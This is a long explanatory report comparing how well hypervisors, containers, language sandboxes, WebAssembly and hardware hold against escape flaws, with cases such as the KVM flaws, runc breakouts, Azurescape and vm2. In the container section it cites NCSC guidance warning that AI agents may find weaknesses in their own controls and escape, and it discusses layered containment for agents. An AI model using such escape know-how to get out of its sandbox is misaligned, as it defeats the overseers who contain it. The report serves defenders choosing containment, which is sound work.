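Google launched kvmCTF in 2024 because Android and Google Cloud depend on KVM. Participants log in to a VM in a Google lab and try to obtain "flags", secret data that proves an exploit worked. The programme pays most for a full escape to the host and less for weaker results.

The three flaws Kim disclosed, which he named ITScape, Januscape and Zapscape, are all in host kernel code. To exploit any of them, an attacker needs root, the Linux administrator account, in the guest.

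| | ITScape | Januscape | Zapscape |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE number | CVE-2026-46316 | CVE-2026-53359 | CVE-2026-64561 |
| Disclosed | June 2026 | July 2026 | August 2026 |
| Host processor | arm64 | Intel and AMD | Intel and AMD |
| Exploitable since | Linux 6.10 (2024) | Linux 2.6.36 (2010) | Linux 5.9 (2020) |
| Nested virtualisation needed | Not among the stated conditions | Yes | Yes |
| Publicly shown | Full escape | Crash of the host | Full escape on AMD |
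| Only claimed | Nothing significant | Full escape | Escape on Intel |
| Known attacks | None reported | None reported | None reported |

ITScape affects hosts with arm64 processors, which are common in phones and increasingly in cloud servers. The flaw is in the KVM code that simulates how an arm64 machine delivers interrupts, the signals that tell a processor to attend to a device. It is a race condition, meaning two operations can interfere if they happen at the wrong moment. VirtFusion's *ITScape (CVE-2026-46316)* explains that a tenant with root in a VM can use the flaw to run code as root on the host, which breaks the isolation of every other VM there. OffSeq, a vulnerability tracker, lists Linux 6.10 as the first affected version, so the flaw was about two years old. VPN Central's *PoC Released for ITScape Linux Kernel KVM Escape Vulnerability* reports that working exploit code is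 public.

Januscape, a flaw in KVM's shadow page tables, went unnoticed for roughly 16 years. KVM reuses its tracking pages to save work, but it looked for a suitable page by memory address without checking the page's type. Two types can share an address, so KVM sometimes picked the wrong page and corrupted its own records (The Hacker News, 2026).

Usually the host kernel detects the damage and halts, which crashes every VM on the machine. Kim's public code causes this crash within seconds to minutes. In rarer cases the kernel reuses the freed page before KVM has finished with it, and KVM then writes to memory that is no longer assigned to it. The attacker can choose the location of that write but not its contents. Kim says he has an unreleased exploit that uses even this limited write to run code as root on the host.

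That claim is plausible, though outsiders can't yet check it. Kim says he submitted the exploit to kvmCTF as a zero-day. If the submission succeeded, the exploit would have worked on a machine Google controlled, but the published accounts are based on his word and don't include the level of reward he received. The crash alone is serious for a cloud company, since any customer who rents one suitable VM could crash every other VM on that host. UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* reported no known exploitation in the wild.

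Zapscape is in the same part of KVM, and this time Kim published the full exploit. KVM checked that a guest's top-level table was still valid, then freed memory to make room for new pages. Freeing memory could invalidate that table, but KVM did not check it again before continuing. The fix moves the check to after the memory is freed. Red Hat (2026) traces the underlying mistake to 2008, but it became dangerous only in 2020, when a change elsewhere in KVM began to rely on an assumption that the old code could violate.

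The public Zapscape exploit creates a file owned by root on an AMD host. The Hacker News (2026) adds that on Intel hosts, but not AMD hosts, the guest must also have access to two different page-table depths. Kim cautioned that an attacker would have to adapt the code to the host's kernel and memory settings before it would run in a commercial cloud. He doesn't claim in his write-up that anyone has used the flaw in an attack.

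Kim demonstrated Zapscape on Linux 7.1.3, one of the versions that Linux developers had released on 4 July to fix Januscape. Operators who installed that version immediately were still exposed to a second, similar escape. Developers had fixed another flaw in the shadow page tables in May, so this old code needed three security fixes in about three months. Once someone looked closely at the code, finding one flaw quickly led to finding others, and there is no way to tell whether anyone had found them earlier and kept them secret.

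The delay in patching Zapscape also gave attackers an advantage. The fix became public on 21 July, but when Kim published his exploit on 6 August, Debian, a widely used version of Linux, still listed the kernels in three of its releases as vulnerable.

Operators could defend against two of the three flaws, Januscape and Zapscape, without waiting for a patch by switching off nested virtualisation for untrusted guests. Some customers need the feature, however, for instance to run VMs inside the servers they rent.

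### The VMware flaws that attackers already had

On 4 March 2025 Broadcom, which owns VMware, published an advisory on three flaws in ESXi and VMware's desktop products. The advisory, *VMSA-2025-0004* (2025), rates them critical overall. Researchers at Microsoft's Threat Intelligence Center had reported the flaws, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and Broadcom confirmed that it had information suggesting attackers had already exploited all three.

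The flaws form an exploit chain. ESXi runs a process named VMX for each VM, much as KVM uses a QEMU process, and sandboxes each VMX process.

| Flaw | Where it was | What it gives an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-22226 | HGFS, the shared-folder feature | A look at VMX's memory |
| CVE-2025-22224 | VMCI, a channel between guest and host | Control of VMX |
| CVE-2025-22225 | ESXi itself | A way from VMX into the ESXi kernel |

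The second flaw in the table is broadly the same kind as Zapscape, in which software checks something and then acts after it has changed. GCVE's database copy of the advisory, *VMSA-2025-0004* (2025), places the flaw in VMCI. Security Affairs' *VMware fixed three actively exploited zero-days in ESX products* describes the third flaw as a sandbox escape, so an attacker on ESXi has to cross two boundaries, as in a browser. Rapid7 (2025) stresses that nobody can exploit the flaws from the network alone, because the attacker must already have privileged access to a VM.

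*The Great VM Escape*, by Huntress, a security company that responds to break-ins, gives a rare account of such a chain in use. It describes attackers who deployed an ESXi escape toolkit in December 2025. They had probably entered through a SonicWall VPN, a product for remote access to a company's network. They then used a domain administrator account, which controls a company's Windows computers, to reach its main login server. SecurityWeek reports that they gathered data there and blocked the victim's access to external networks before running the exploit and installing a backdoor on the hypervisor.

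The backdoor communicated with the guest over VSOCK, a direct channel between VM and host. Traffic on this channel never crosses the network, so firewalls can't monitor it, according to Hackread's *MAESTRO Toolkit Exploiting VMware VM Escape Vulnerabilities*. This may explain why attackers who already controlled the Windows network used a VM escape, when many ransomware groups reach ESXi with stolen administrator passwords and no exploit.

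Huntress thinks the toolkit's developers may have built it more than a year before Broadcom's advisory on the flaws. Press accounts disagree on the date. Petri's *New ESXi Exploit Breaks VM Isolation and Compromises Hypervisors* puts the start of development as early as February 2024, and Hackread gives 2 November 2023, though the dates may refer to different parts of the toolkit. Either date would mean that a working escape from ESXi existed for at least a year before VMware's customers had a fix.

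A build date shows when someone wrote the code, not when anyone first ran it against a victim, so it isn't enough to support Hackread's conclusion that the attackers were probably using the escape throughout that time. Huntress considers the link to the three flaws likely but not definite, according to Particle.news' *Huntress Uncovers Pre-Disclosure ESXi VM-Escape Toolkit Used in December Intrusion*. If the link is correct, the December attack used n-days, and installing Broadcom's update would have stopped the escape.

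A folder in the toolkit had a simplified Chinese name meaning "All version escape - delivery". Huntress infers that the developer was well resourced and probably in a Chinese-speaking region. The word "delivery" is weak evidence that the developer was making the toolkit for somebody else, which would resemble the trade in iPhone exploit kits.

The dates also suggest that the contest record made ESXi look stronger than it was. Thach became the first person to break ESXi at Pwn2Own in May 2025, eight years after the first Workstation escapes there. Broadcom had confirmed real attacks two months earlier, and the toolkit was probably more than a year old by the time of the contest. Attackers therefore seem to have had an ESXi escape for at least the last of those eight years.

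### How many Xen flaws reach a hardened system?

Xen, another open-source hypervisor, publishes a numbered advisory for every security flaw. Qubes OS is a desktop operating system that runs a user's work, browsing and other activities in separate Xen VMs. Its developers review each advisory and have recorded that most of the flaws did not affect the security of Qubes.

Some of the difference comes from the way the project counts. It leaves out flaws that only let a guest crash the machine, which matter much less on a personal computer than on a server with many customers. Other advisories concern features or processors that Qubes doesn't use. Some of Xen's flaws would gain an attacker very little on Qubes because of how its developers have arranged the system. For example, when a VM needs QEMU to simulate devices, Qubes runs QEMU inside a separate small VM. An attacker who took over QEMU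 through a flaw like VENOM would still be inside that small VM, whereas on many ordinary Xen systems the same attack put the attacker in the privileged VM that manages the whole machine.

Some of the advisories that did affect Qubes were about leaks through shared processors, which no fix to Xen's own logic could fully prevent. Others were about flaws in Xen's core. The worst of these, XSA-148, was disclosed by Xen in October 2015. It was in the code that handles memory for paravirtualised guests, an older kind of VM whose kernel asks the hypervisor to update its page tables. Xen didn't properly check one type of request, so a malicious guest could use such requests to gain control of all the machine's memory. The flaw had been there for more than six years. Running QEMU in a separate VM didn't protect against the attack, because it didn't involve QEMU. After further flaws were found in the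 same code, the Qubes developers moved most of their VMs to a mode in which the processor translates guests' memory addresses.

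## How well have containers held against kernel and runtime flaws?

A container shares the host's kernel, so a single flaw in the kernel or the runtime (the software that starts containers) can let an attacker reach the host. Researchers have repeatedly found both kinds of flaw, and one Google bounty programme received 42 working exploits for the Linux kernel in about three years.

### Why one kernel flaw can defeat every container on a host

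The kernel isolates containers using records in its memory of which user each process belongs to, what special rights it has and which namespaces it is in. An attacker who can make the kernel write to the wrong place in memory can change those records to give a process full rights and the host's view of the files. The attacker can then reach every other container on the machine. In a virtual machine, the same flaw gives the attacker control of only the guest.

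Operators can reduce the amount of kernel code that a container can reach or misuse. NCC Group, a security consultancy, describes the main Linux features for this in a white paper on hardening containers. They work in different ways:

- **System-call filters.** Docker's default seccomp filter blocks a few dozen of the more than 300 calls that Linux offers, mostly ones that ordinary applications never use.
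- **Dropped privileges.** Linux divides the powers of root into separate capabilities, such as the right to load new code into the kernel. By default, root in a Docker container keeps only a few of them, although an operator can hand them all back by starting a "privileged" container.
- **User namespaces.** These map root inside the container to an ordinary user outside it. If the process gets hold of a host file, the kernel then applies an ordinary user's permissions.
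- **Mandatory access control.** Systems such as AppArmor and SELinux enforce a central policy on what each program may touch, whichever user runs it.

User namespaces can also help an attacker. A program that creates one has root's capabilities inside it, and can then call kernel code that Linux otherwise reserves for root, such as the code that sets up network filtering. Docker's default system-call filter therefore stops code in a container from creating user namespaces.

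None of these features helps much when the flaw is in something every program needs. Dirty Pipe, which the programmer Max Kellermann disclosed in March 2022, was in the code for pipes, the channels through which one program passes data to another. The kernel failed to clear an old marker when it reused part of a pipe, so a program could change the kernel's cached copy of a file it was only allowed to read. Containers started from the same image (a packaged set of files) often share those cached copies, so code in one container could alter a program that other containers were about to run. Researchers also used the flaw to alter the host's copy of runc and gain root on the host. The attack relied on ordinary system calls, which a filter can't block without breaking normal software.

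### Google's bounty for kernel exploits

In 2020, Google began paying for kernel exploits through kCTF, a programme to test the Linux kernel and Google Kubernetes Engine, the company's service for running containers. Kubernetes is a system that manages containers across many machines. Google raised the top reward to $50,000 in 2021 and to $133,000 by August 2022.

Koczka (2023) reports in *Our learnings from 42 Linux kernel exploits, we are limiting io_uring* that the programme had received 42 exploits by June 2023. Google (2023) put the total paid to researchers at $1.8 million. If all of it went to the 42 exploits, the average was about $43,000, far less than kvmCTF's top reward for a KVM escape. The rewards don't measure how much work an exploit took, but they were high enough to attract more than one kernel exploit a month.

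In the year before the report, 60% of submissions to the programme exploited a single component, io_uring, and Google paid around $1 million for io_uring exploits. Every submission that got past Google's experimental defences also used io_uring.

io_uring makes programs faster by letting them place many requests to the kernel in a shared queue, instead of making a separate system call for each. A seccomp filter can block io_uring altogether, but if it allows io_uring, it doesn't check the requests in the queue. io_uring was also fairly new, and its developers were still adding to it.

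Google judged io_uring safe only for trusted components. It disabled io_uring on ChromeOS and its own production servers, blocked Android apps from using it, and was looking into disabling it by default in Autopilot, a managed version of its Kubernetes service. Docker's developers later removed io_uring from the system calls that Docker's default filter allows.

Researchers exploited another io_uring flaw, CVE-2023-21400, to take over the kernel of Google's Pixel 7 phone, which soon raised questions about how much the Android filter covered. Koczka replied that the filter applies to user apps but not to system services, and that in his personal view a malicious app could not exploit the flaw directly. An attacker would first have to take over a system component. The attackers who escaped Chrome through the Android Runtime in 2025 did take over a system component, so this extra step is a real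 obstacle but one that attackers can overcome. Google also planned to use SELinux to restrict io_uring to a few system processes.

In June 2023 Google moved its kernel rewards to a new programme, kernelCTF, which paid up to $133,337. One of its targets runs with io_uring disabled and, on a newer kernel version, with the network filtering code nftables disabled too. Google's published rules allow a reward only for the first submission for each kernel version of that target, so the number of rewards is a poor guide to how many working exploits people have.

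New kernel flaws kept appearing in 2026. Researchers published Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and at least one other Linux flaw within about ten days, and each let an ordinary user become root. At Pwn2Own Berlin in May, an IBM researcher who competes as chompie won $20,000 for using a race condition to become root on Red Hat Linux, Childs reports. Such a flaw doesn't always let an attacker escape a container, because the container's filter may block the vulnerable code or the exploit may need a capability that the container lacks. But operators have to check each new flaw to know whether a particular container is safe, and patching the host is usually quicker.

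### Root on the host, files from the container

Docker and many other products rely on runc, which normally runs as root on the host. While setting up a container, runc works with files that an attacker may have prepared. If one of those files differs from what runc was written to handle, runc can be made to use its privileges to do what the attacker wants.

In February 2019, the runc developers fixed CVE-2019-5736, a flaw that let code escape from a container. When runc entered a container to start a process, malicious code inside could overwrite runc's program file on the host. The next time someone used runc, the host ran the attacker's code as root.

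In January 2024 the security company Snyk published four flaws under the name Leaky Vessels. One was CVE-2024-21626, the runc flaw that left a host directory open to the container. The other three were in BuildKit, which Docker uses to build images. One of these could make BuildKit delete files on the host while cleaning up after a build, so building an untrusted image could damage the host even if the operator never ran it.

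Three more runc flaws became public in November 2025. *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025) explains why each one worked. Linux presents many settings as files in the directory /proc, and some of these settings apply to the whole machine. runc hides such a file from a container by covering it with the container's own copy of /dev/null, an empty dummy file. In the first flaw, CVE-2025-31133, an attacker could replace the dummy with a link to a different settings file, and runc would then make that file writable. An attacker could write to some of these files to crash the host or make the kernel run a program outside the container with full rights.

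The second flaw, CVE-2025-52565, was the same mistake in the code that sets up a container's console. The third, CVE-2025-52881, let an attacker redirect writes made by runc itself. One such write applies the AppArmor or SELinux label that restricts the container, so redirecting it removed that protection and made the other two flaws easier to exploit.

Sarai lists which defences work against each flaw:

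| Defence | CVE-2025-31133 | CVE-2025-52565 | CVE-2025-52881 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User namespace that excludes the host's root | Blocks it | Blocks it | Not listed as a defence |
| No root user in the container | Blocks it | Blocks it | Not listed as a defence |
| AppArmor, default profile | Blocks it, but not in combination with CVE-2025-52881 | Does not help | Does not stop the full attack |
| SELinux, default policy | Does not help | Should block it, but not in combination with CVE-2025-52881 | Does not stop the full attack |
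| Running runc itself without root | Not listed separately | Not listed separately | Blocks most of the harmful writes |

The defences that held up best took root's rights away from the container or from runc. AppArmor and SELinux did worse because they depend on runc to apply their labels correctly.

An attacker could use the three flaws only by influencing how a container starts, for example through a malicious image or build file. Code inside a running container could not have used them unless it could build or start another. This requirement offers less protection with a coding agent, because building and starting containers is an ordinary part of software development.

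The runc developers had known for years that the third attack was possible. It bypassed their fix for a 2019 flaw, a fix that Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025) describes as incomplete. They had discussed the weakness at conferences as future work and were preparing a thorough repair when other researchers reported it. The eventual fix took more than 20 patches. An early version, which some vendors received in advance, could fail to start containers on very busy machines, about 3% of the time in Sarai's worst-case test. The developers corrected this before the public release, but such side effects give operators a reason to test security updates before installing them, which lengthens the patch gap.

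Sarai calls these "very easy-to-make logic flaws", and the developers of two other runtimes, crun and youki, found similar ones in their own code. runc is written in Go and youki in Rust, but memory-safe languages do not prevent logic errors like these or the ones used in some browser escapes. LXC, an older container system, had similar bugs, but its developers did not treat them as security flaws because their policy is that a container without a user namespace is fundamentally insecure. LXC's record of registered flaws will therefore look better than runc's even where the code has the same weakness.

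### NVIDIA's Container Toolkit

Containers that run AI models usually need a graphics processor, and NVIDIA's Container Toolkit gives them access to one. When a container starts, the toolkit runs privileged code on the host to attach NVIDIA's drivers and devices, so it can have the same kind of mistake as runc.

Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz reported CVE-2024-0132, a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit that NVIDIA fixed in September 2024. The toolkit checked a path in the container before using it, but an attacker could change the path in between, so a malicious image could gain access to the host's files. The fix was incomplete, and NVIDIA issued a second one in February 2025 under a new number, CVE-2025-23359.

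Wiz disclosed a different flaw, CVE-2025-23266, in July 2025. One of the toolkit's privileged helper programs accepted settings from the container image, including one that tells a program to load extra code. An image could use this setting to run an attacker's code as root on the host. The patch for the earlier path-checking error did not fix this flaw, because the helper relied on a different part of the image.

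At Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, chompie exploited the toolkit again with a single bug and won $50,000. A team from Interrupt Labs tried on the same day but could not get its exploit working in time. Childs does not describe the winning bug, so it is unclear whether it fits the pattern of the earlier ones. Either way, adding the toolkit to a host also adds privileged code that a container without a graphics processor would never reach.

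### From one Azure customer to another

Azure Container Instances is a Microsoft service that runs customers' containers on machines Microsoft manages. In 2021 researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that a malicious customer could run code in other customers' containers and steal their secrets. *Finding Azurescape* calls this the first cross-account container takeover in a public cloud.

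Cado Security's *Quick Recap* links the container escape that began the attack to CVE-2019-5736, a flaw in the runc runtime, and notes that Azure was running a version of runc from October 2016. A fix had been available for more than two years, so Microsoft's customers were exposed to a known flaw that they could not patch themselves.

Escaping the container put the researchers on a node, one of the machines in a Kubernetes cluster. To reach other customers, they needed another weakness. They watched the node's traffic for an access token, a digital pass that one part of the system presents to another, and found one with far more rights than it needed. The token let them run commands in containers elsewhere in the cluster. Palo Alto Networks' *What You Need to Know About Azurescape* reports no known use of the flaws in a real attack.

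Microsoft closed the route between customers by September 2021, but some containers still started with an old version of runc. *Azure Container Instances Escape* (groompang, 2022) describes how another group of researchers used CVE-2019-5736 that November to escape from a container in the same service. They could not reach other customers' data because Azure gave each account its own node. They were still looking for a way to take over the cluster when Microsoft updated runc in January 2022. The container failed in both cases, and the harm depended on what the attacker could do from the node.

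### Containers as an inner layer

Aqua Security's *Container isolation* quotes Google's statement that "a container isn't a strong security boundary", along with similar warnings from Dan Walsh of Red Hat. Aqua sells container security products and may benefit from such warnings, but Google and Red Hat depend on containers commercially and have little reason to exaggerate their weakness.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published guidance on containers in February 2024, which LexisNexis (2024) summarises as advice on building and running images securely, with trusted software only. Running only trusted software would exclude the malicious images that exploit most of the runtime flaws above, but this is hard to do with an AI agent that downloads packages and writes its own programs.

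In August 2026 the NCSC issued interim guidance on AI agents, prompted by several incidents of what it called "unsanctioned or unintended activity", according to Heaton (2026) in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*. The NCSC warned that agents may find weaknesses in their own technical controls and escape. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that for higher-risk uses the NCSC recommends robust sandboxes and denying network access by default where possible. The NCSC also advises operators to separate the agent from its supporting infrastructure and from the servers that run the model. Azurescape illustrates the value of this separation, since an escape does less damage if the machine outside the container holds no powerful credentials.

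On the kernel record alone, an ordinary container is a poor choice as the only barrier around code that may be trying to get out, but it is still useful inside a virtual machine. All three of Kim's KVM escapes required root in the guest. If an operator runs an agent as an ordinary user in a container within the guest, the agent has to exploit a flaw in the guest's kernel before it can attempt such an escape. That takes a new Linux exploit if the guest is up to date, but a published one may be enough if it isn't. The container adds little overhead because it shares the guest's kernel.

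## Why did sandboxes inside programming languages fail?

A sandbox inside a programming language runs trusted and untrusted code in the same process, with the same memory and the same rights on the machine, and relies on the language to keep them apart. The trusted and untrusted code share much more than a container and its host, which share a kernel. Java, Python and JavaScript have all had such sandboxes. People escaped so often, or the sandboxes took so much work to maintain, that the sandboxes' own developers came to recommend separate processes, containers or virtual machines.

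The design is attractive because it is fast and convenient. Two pieces of code in one process can use the same objects, so they don't have to copy data to each other as separate processes do.

### How one leaked object can undo the sandbox

Programs in these languages work with objects, which combine data with functions that act on it. Code can use an object only through a reference, which is a value that leads to the object. The sandbox therefore withholds references to dangerous objects, such as those that open files or start other programs, from untrusted code. The operating system can't enforce this restriction because the trusted and untrusted code run in the same process, so it gives both the same access.

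In Python and JavaScript, code can use most objects to reach others, such as the object's class, the function that created it and sometimes the environment in which that function runs. If a single object from the trusted side crosses the boundary, untrusted code can follow these links until it reaches something dangerous. GCVE's *CVE-2026-43997* (2026) describes a case in vm2, a JavaScript sandbox, where code that obtained one basic built-in object from the host had several ways to escape. Errors often cause such leaks, because a trusted function that fails may pass its caller an error object created on the trusted side.

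Developers usually respond by forbidding the operations an attacker used. But the list has to include every operation that leads to a dangerous object, including those written for some unrelated purpose. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Vm2 package* records several gaps that people found in vm2's restrictions in 2026:

| What the operator tried to block or limit | What untrusted code could still use |
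|---|---|
| The module for reading and writing files | A second version of the same module |
| The public modules for network access | Internal modules that also send and receive web traffic |
| The module that starts other programs, under its longer name | The same module |
| Large reservations of memory | Two other functions that reserve memory |

A list of forbidden operations also goes out of date as the language grows. One vm2 escape worked only on version 25 of Node.js, the software that runs JavaScript outside a browser, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-26956* (2026). A list of permitted operations ages better, because a new function stays forbidden until someone permits it. But a permitted function may do more than the operator realises. In two of the cases GitLab lists, the operator had allowed only an encryption or database module, and untrusted code could use it to load a program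 into the host process.

Even a perfect list would not stop hardware leaks such as Spectre, which can let code read memory in its own process that it has no reference to.

### Java's Security Manager

From its first release in 1996, Java let web pages run small programs called applets. A component named the Security Manager denied them access to files and the network, while code already on the machine could do anything. Mullan (2021) recalls in *JEP 411*, the proposal to retire the Security Manager, that Java 1.0 had only eight core packages, so it was feasible for every sensitive function in them to call the Security Manager first.

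Java then grew quickly, and from version 1.2 users could grant particular permissions to particular code. Before a sensitive operation, the Security Manager checked the permissions of all the code that had led to it, so an applet could not get around its limits by calling a trusted function to open a file. But some trusted functions needed permissions that their callers lacked. For example, Java had to read its own time-zone file to tell a program the local time, even if the program wasn't allowed to read files. The time function therefore had to invoke its own permission to read the file.

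Mullan and Buckley, in *JEP 486*, count over 1,200 methods that had to raise their privileges like this, and over 1,000 that had to check permissions. An error in any of them could give untrusted code a right it should not have. Mullan also notes that some permissions let a program perform a series of individually safe operations whose overall effect was unsafe.

Attackers exploited errors of this kind in 2012 and 2013. In August 2012 they used CVE-2012-4681, in which trusted library code looked up restricted internal classes for an applet. The applet could then switch off the Security Manager and run with all the user's permissions. Oracle, which owns Java, released a fix on 30 August, but the Polish research firm Security Explorations said it had reported the underlying flaws in April.

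Another zero-day, CVE-2013-0422, was in criminals' exploit kits by January 2013, and the US government advised people to disable Java in their browsers. Oracle's fix also required the user's consent before an unsigned applet could run. In February, Facebook and Apple disclosed that a Java exploit on a website for developers had infected their employees' computers.

CVE-2013-1493, which Oracle fixed in March 2013, was a memory-corruption flaw rather than a faulty permission check. Java is a memory-safe language, but parts of its library were written in C, and an applet could corrupt memory through the code that handled colours in images. Attackers used this to overwrite the record of whether the Security Manager was on. That record was in the same process as the applet, so no other boundary protected it.

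In 2018, Oracle's version of Java dropped the browser plug-in that ran applets. Java 17 deprecated the Security Manager in 2021, meaning it still worked but developers should expect its removal, and Java 24 permanently disabled it in 2025.

The maintainers say mostly that the Security Manager was burdensome and little used. Applets were gone, and it could not address 19 of the 25 most dangerous types of software weakness on an industry list from 2020. Java left it off by default for programs started from the command line because it was slow. It also had no partial setting, so a developer who only wanted to limit which files a program could read had to work out and grant every other permission the program needed. Mullan and Buckley add that few applications enabled it, and most of those granted their code every permission.

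The two proposals therefore show that detailed permissions inside a language take a lot of work to maintain and that developers rarely use them. They are little evidence of how well the sandbox resisted attack, and the zero-days are a better guide to that. In *Why JEP 411 Will Have a Negative Impact on Java Security*, Firmstone objects to the removal on the principle of least privilege, under which each piece of code gets only the rights it needs. The objection has some merit, since a container around a Java program gives all the code inside it the same rights. But the sandbox did not provide least privilege either, because most of its users switched it on and then overrode it.

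Mullan and Buckley advise developers to sandbox Java programs from outside, with containers, hypervisors or operating-system features such as seccomp. Their plan deletes more than 50,000 lines of code, including tests that checked that old sandbox escapes no longer worked.

### Python's restricted modes and pysandbox

Python once included two modules for running untrusted code, rexec and Bastion. Newer features of the language gave code more ways to get from one object to another, and Python's developers knew of security holes that they could not readily fix. They disabled both modules in Python 2.3, released in 2003, and dropped them from Python 3.

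A programmer called Tav challenged Python's developers to break his sandbox, and they quickly did. Victor Stinner, a Python developer, still thought the idea worth pursuing. Working outside the core project, he released a sandbox called pysandbox in June 2010. It powered a chat bot that ran any Python code people sent it, and most of the bot's users were trying to break it.

In *The pysandbox project is broken*, Stinner (2013) describes the next three years. The first escape came after three months. Code in the sandbox could alter the table of built-in functions, and so change the functions that enforced the restrictions. He blocked the usual ways to change the table, but someone immediately found another. In 2013, contestants in a security contest found two more flaws in pysandbox within a day.

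One of the two flaws involved Python's compiler, which prints the faulty line when it finds a syntax error. An attacker could make it compile a file that wasn't Python code, then read that file from the error message. Stinner had blocked the functions that open files but not an unrelated function that opened them indirectly. The other flaw was that Python attaches a record of the running functions to each error, which an attacker could follow back to the trusted code's variables.

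Stinner concluded that pysandbox was "broken by design". Its security depended on the whole Python interpreter, whose main parts contained more than 126,000 lines of C, and a single bug anywhere in it was enough for an escape. The protections also made the sandbox nearly useless. Sandboxed programs could not even delete an entry from a dictionary, one of Python's basic data structures. The project's page now recommends running Python inside a sandbox instead of putting a sandbox inside Python.

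Stinner had seen an example of the better arrangement years earlier. In *Challenge* (2010), he recounts finding seven vulnerabilities in an hour in what he took to be the Python sandbox of App Engine, Google's service for hosting web applications. Google told him that the code only imitated the real sandbox so that developers could test their programs, and that the real one worked at the level of the operating system.

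Other Python developers mostly agreed with Stinner's verdict. Coghlan (2013), in *The pysandbox project is broken*, wrote that the only sandboxes he even remotely trusted were platform-level ones, such as SELinux and Linux containers. Fijalkowski (2013), in the same discussion, replied that the sandbox in PyPy, an alternative version of Python, did work. They disagreed less than it seems, because PyPy's sandbox restricts the whole Python process's access to the system and does not try to separate two kinds of code inside the process. Stinner describes this design as similar to seccomp.

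### vm2 and the escapes that kept coming

vm2 places a proxy, an object that stands in for another and checks each use of it, at every point where sandboxed JavaScript meets the host. Semgrep's *The indomitable maintainer spirit versus the indifferent cruelty of JavaScript* puts its users at more than 200,000 projects on GitHub, the code-hosting site, at the time its developers gave it up.

In spring 2023 vm2's developers fixed four critical escapes in less than six weeks, each with a severity score of 9.8. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency issued alerts for the first on 10 April (*Critical Vulnerability in vm2 Library*, 2023) and the fourth on 19 May (*Critical Vulnerability in vm2 Sandbox Library*, 2023). On 23 May, SeungHyun Lee of KAIST, a South Korean university, reported flaws that the developers could not fix. One maintainer explained in vm2's *Discontinued* that fixing them would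 have meant changing the whole sandboxing strategy. He added that most of the recent flaws arose because Node.js itself intercepted operations that vm2 expected the JavaScript engine to handle.

The vm2 project closed in July 2023 with two critical escapes unpatched, although its older documentation still described it as immune to all known methods of attack. Patrik Simek, who had started vm2 nine years earlier, wrote in the closing notice that the growing complexity of Node.js had made the project unsustainable.

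vm2 returned in late 2025 with version 3.10.0, which Averlon's *CVE-2023-37466* lists as containing a patch for one of the two flaws. By January 2026 someone had found a way past the filtering in the same part of vm2, the code that handles delayed results, as heise online's *JavaScript Sandbox vm2* reports. Another critical escape, in August, exploited a weakness that an earlier fix had left open.

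GitLab's list had 45 entries for vm2 in 2026 by late November, compared with four for 2023. The increase exaggerates any decline in vm2's security, because many of the 45 are crashes, data leaks or flaws that matter only with unusual settings, and people were evidently searching harder. But at least seven describe a way round an earlier fix, which suggests that the developers were often closing one route to an object while others stayed open. The official record for the two 2026 flaws that GCVE describes lists public demonstration code but no active attacks.

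vm2's current documentation is much franker than the old one. It expects researchers to find new escapes, and strongly recommends stronger isolation for code from completely untrusted sources.

### n8n and the cost of an escape

n8n is a tool for automating tasks across different services, and its users can add short pieces of JavaScript or Python to a workflow. It often stores the passwords and access keys for every service it connects, so an escape can expose much more than the machine it runs on.

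In December 2025 n8n's developers disclosed CVE-2025-68613, a flaw rated 9.9 out of 10 for severity that let a user's JavaScript reach Node.js objects and run commands on the server. Researchers bypassed the fix within about two months. The security company JFrog published two more escapes in January 2026, one from the JavaScript filter and one from the Python filter. The JavaScript escape relied on an old, little-used feature of the language that the filter did not cover. The attacker needed an account that could edit workflows, which is easy to get in many companies.

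An attacker using JFrog's Python escape could take over the whole n8n installation if n8n ran the code on the same system as its main program. Operators could limit the attacker's control to a separate container by running the code there.

### WebAssembly starts with nothing

WebAssembly is a compact format for compiled programs. Browsers have supported it since 2017, and servers can run it too. A WebAssembly program, called a module, has its own block of memory and, in the first version of the standard, fewer than 200 simple instructions. None of them opens a file or sends data. The module can do these things only by calling functions that its host has supplied.

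This removes the weakness that defeated pysandbox and vm2. A basic module handles numbers, and the addresses it uses are positions within its own memory, so it has no chain of objects to follow into the host. To escape, an attacker needs a flaw in the runtime (the software that translates and runs the module) or a supplied function that does too much.

In 2021 the developers of Cranelift, a compiler that several runtimes use, fixed an error that could let a WebAssembly module reach memory outside its own. In 2023 they fixed another, CVE-2023-26489, which affected the runtime Wasmtime and scored 9.9 out of 10 for severity. The compiler miscalculated some addresses on common processors, so a module could read or write memory gigabytes away from its own. Like the flaws in Chrome's V8, these were compiler errors, and they gave access to the host's process because the module ran inside it.

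n8n provides an example of a host that supplied too much. Its older Python feature used Pyodide, a version of Python compiled to WebAssembly, but n8n ran it inside Node.js and relied on a list of blocked Python features. In CVE-2025-68668, a user could get round the list and run commands on the server through functions that connected Python to Node.js. WebAssembly's own isolation still worked, but the host had left a way out of it.

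Browsers expose WebAssembly to every website, so a lack of attention from attackers can't fully explain its better record. At the Pwn2Own contest in 2024, Manfred Paul used a flaw in Chrome's WebAssembly code to take control of the renderer, though not to escape it. Age doesn't explain the record well either, because vm2 was more than ten years old when its worst year for reported flaws began, and Java's sandbox was 16 when attackers were exploiting it widely.

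WebAssembly's design is most likely the reason there have been no escapes through leaked objects. It is harder to judge how often the server runtimes contain compiler errors, because attackers have had much less reason to study these runtimes than to study browsers or the Linux kernel. An operator who runs hostile code in such a runtime still needs a process sandbox or a virtual machine around it.

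## Can attackers cross a boundary through the hardware itself?

Researchers have stolen data from neighbouring virtual machines and taken over whole computers by exploiting how processors and memory chips behave. These attacks work only on particular hardware, and many are slow. Nobody has publicly reported one against a commercial cloud outside research. Full protection often slows computers so much that operators settle for partial defences, which researchers have repeatedly bypassed.

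### How a processor's predictions leak data

A processor can run hundreds of instructions in the time it takes to fetch one piece of data from main memory. To avoid waiting, it keeps copies of recently used data in a cache, a small and much faster store on the chip. A program can therefore time its own reads to work out whether the data was already in the cache.

Processors also work ahead, using a technique called speculative execution. When the next step depends on data that has not arrived, the processor predicts the outcome and carries on. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results, but the data it loaded along the way stays in the cache.

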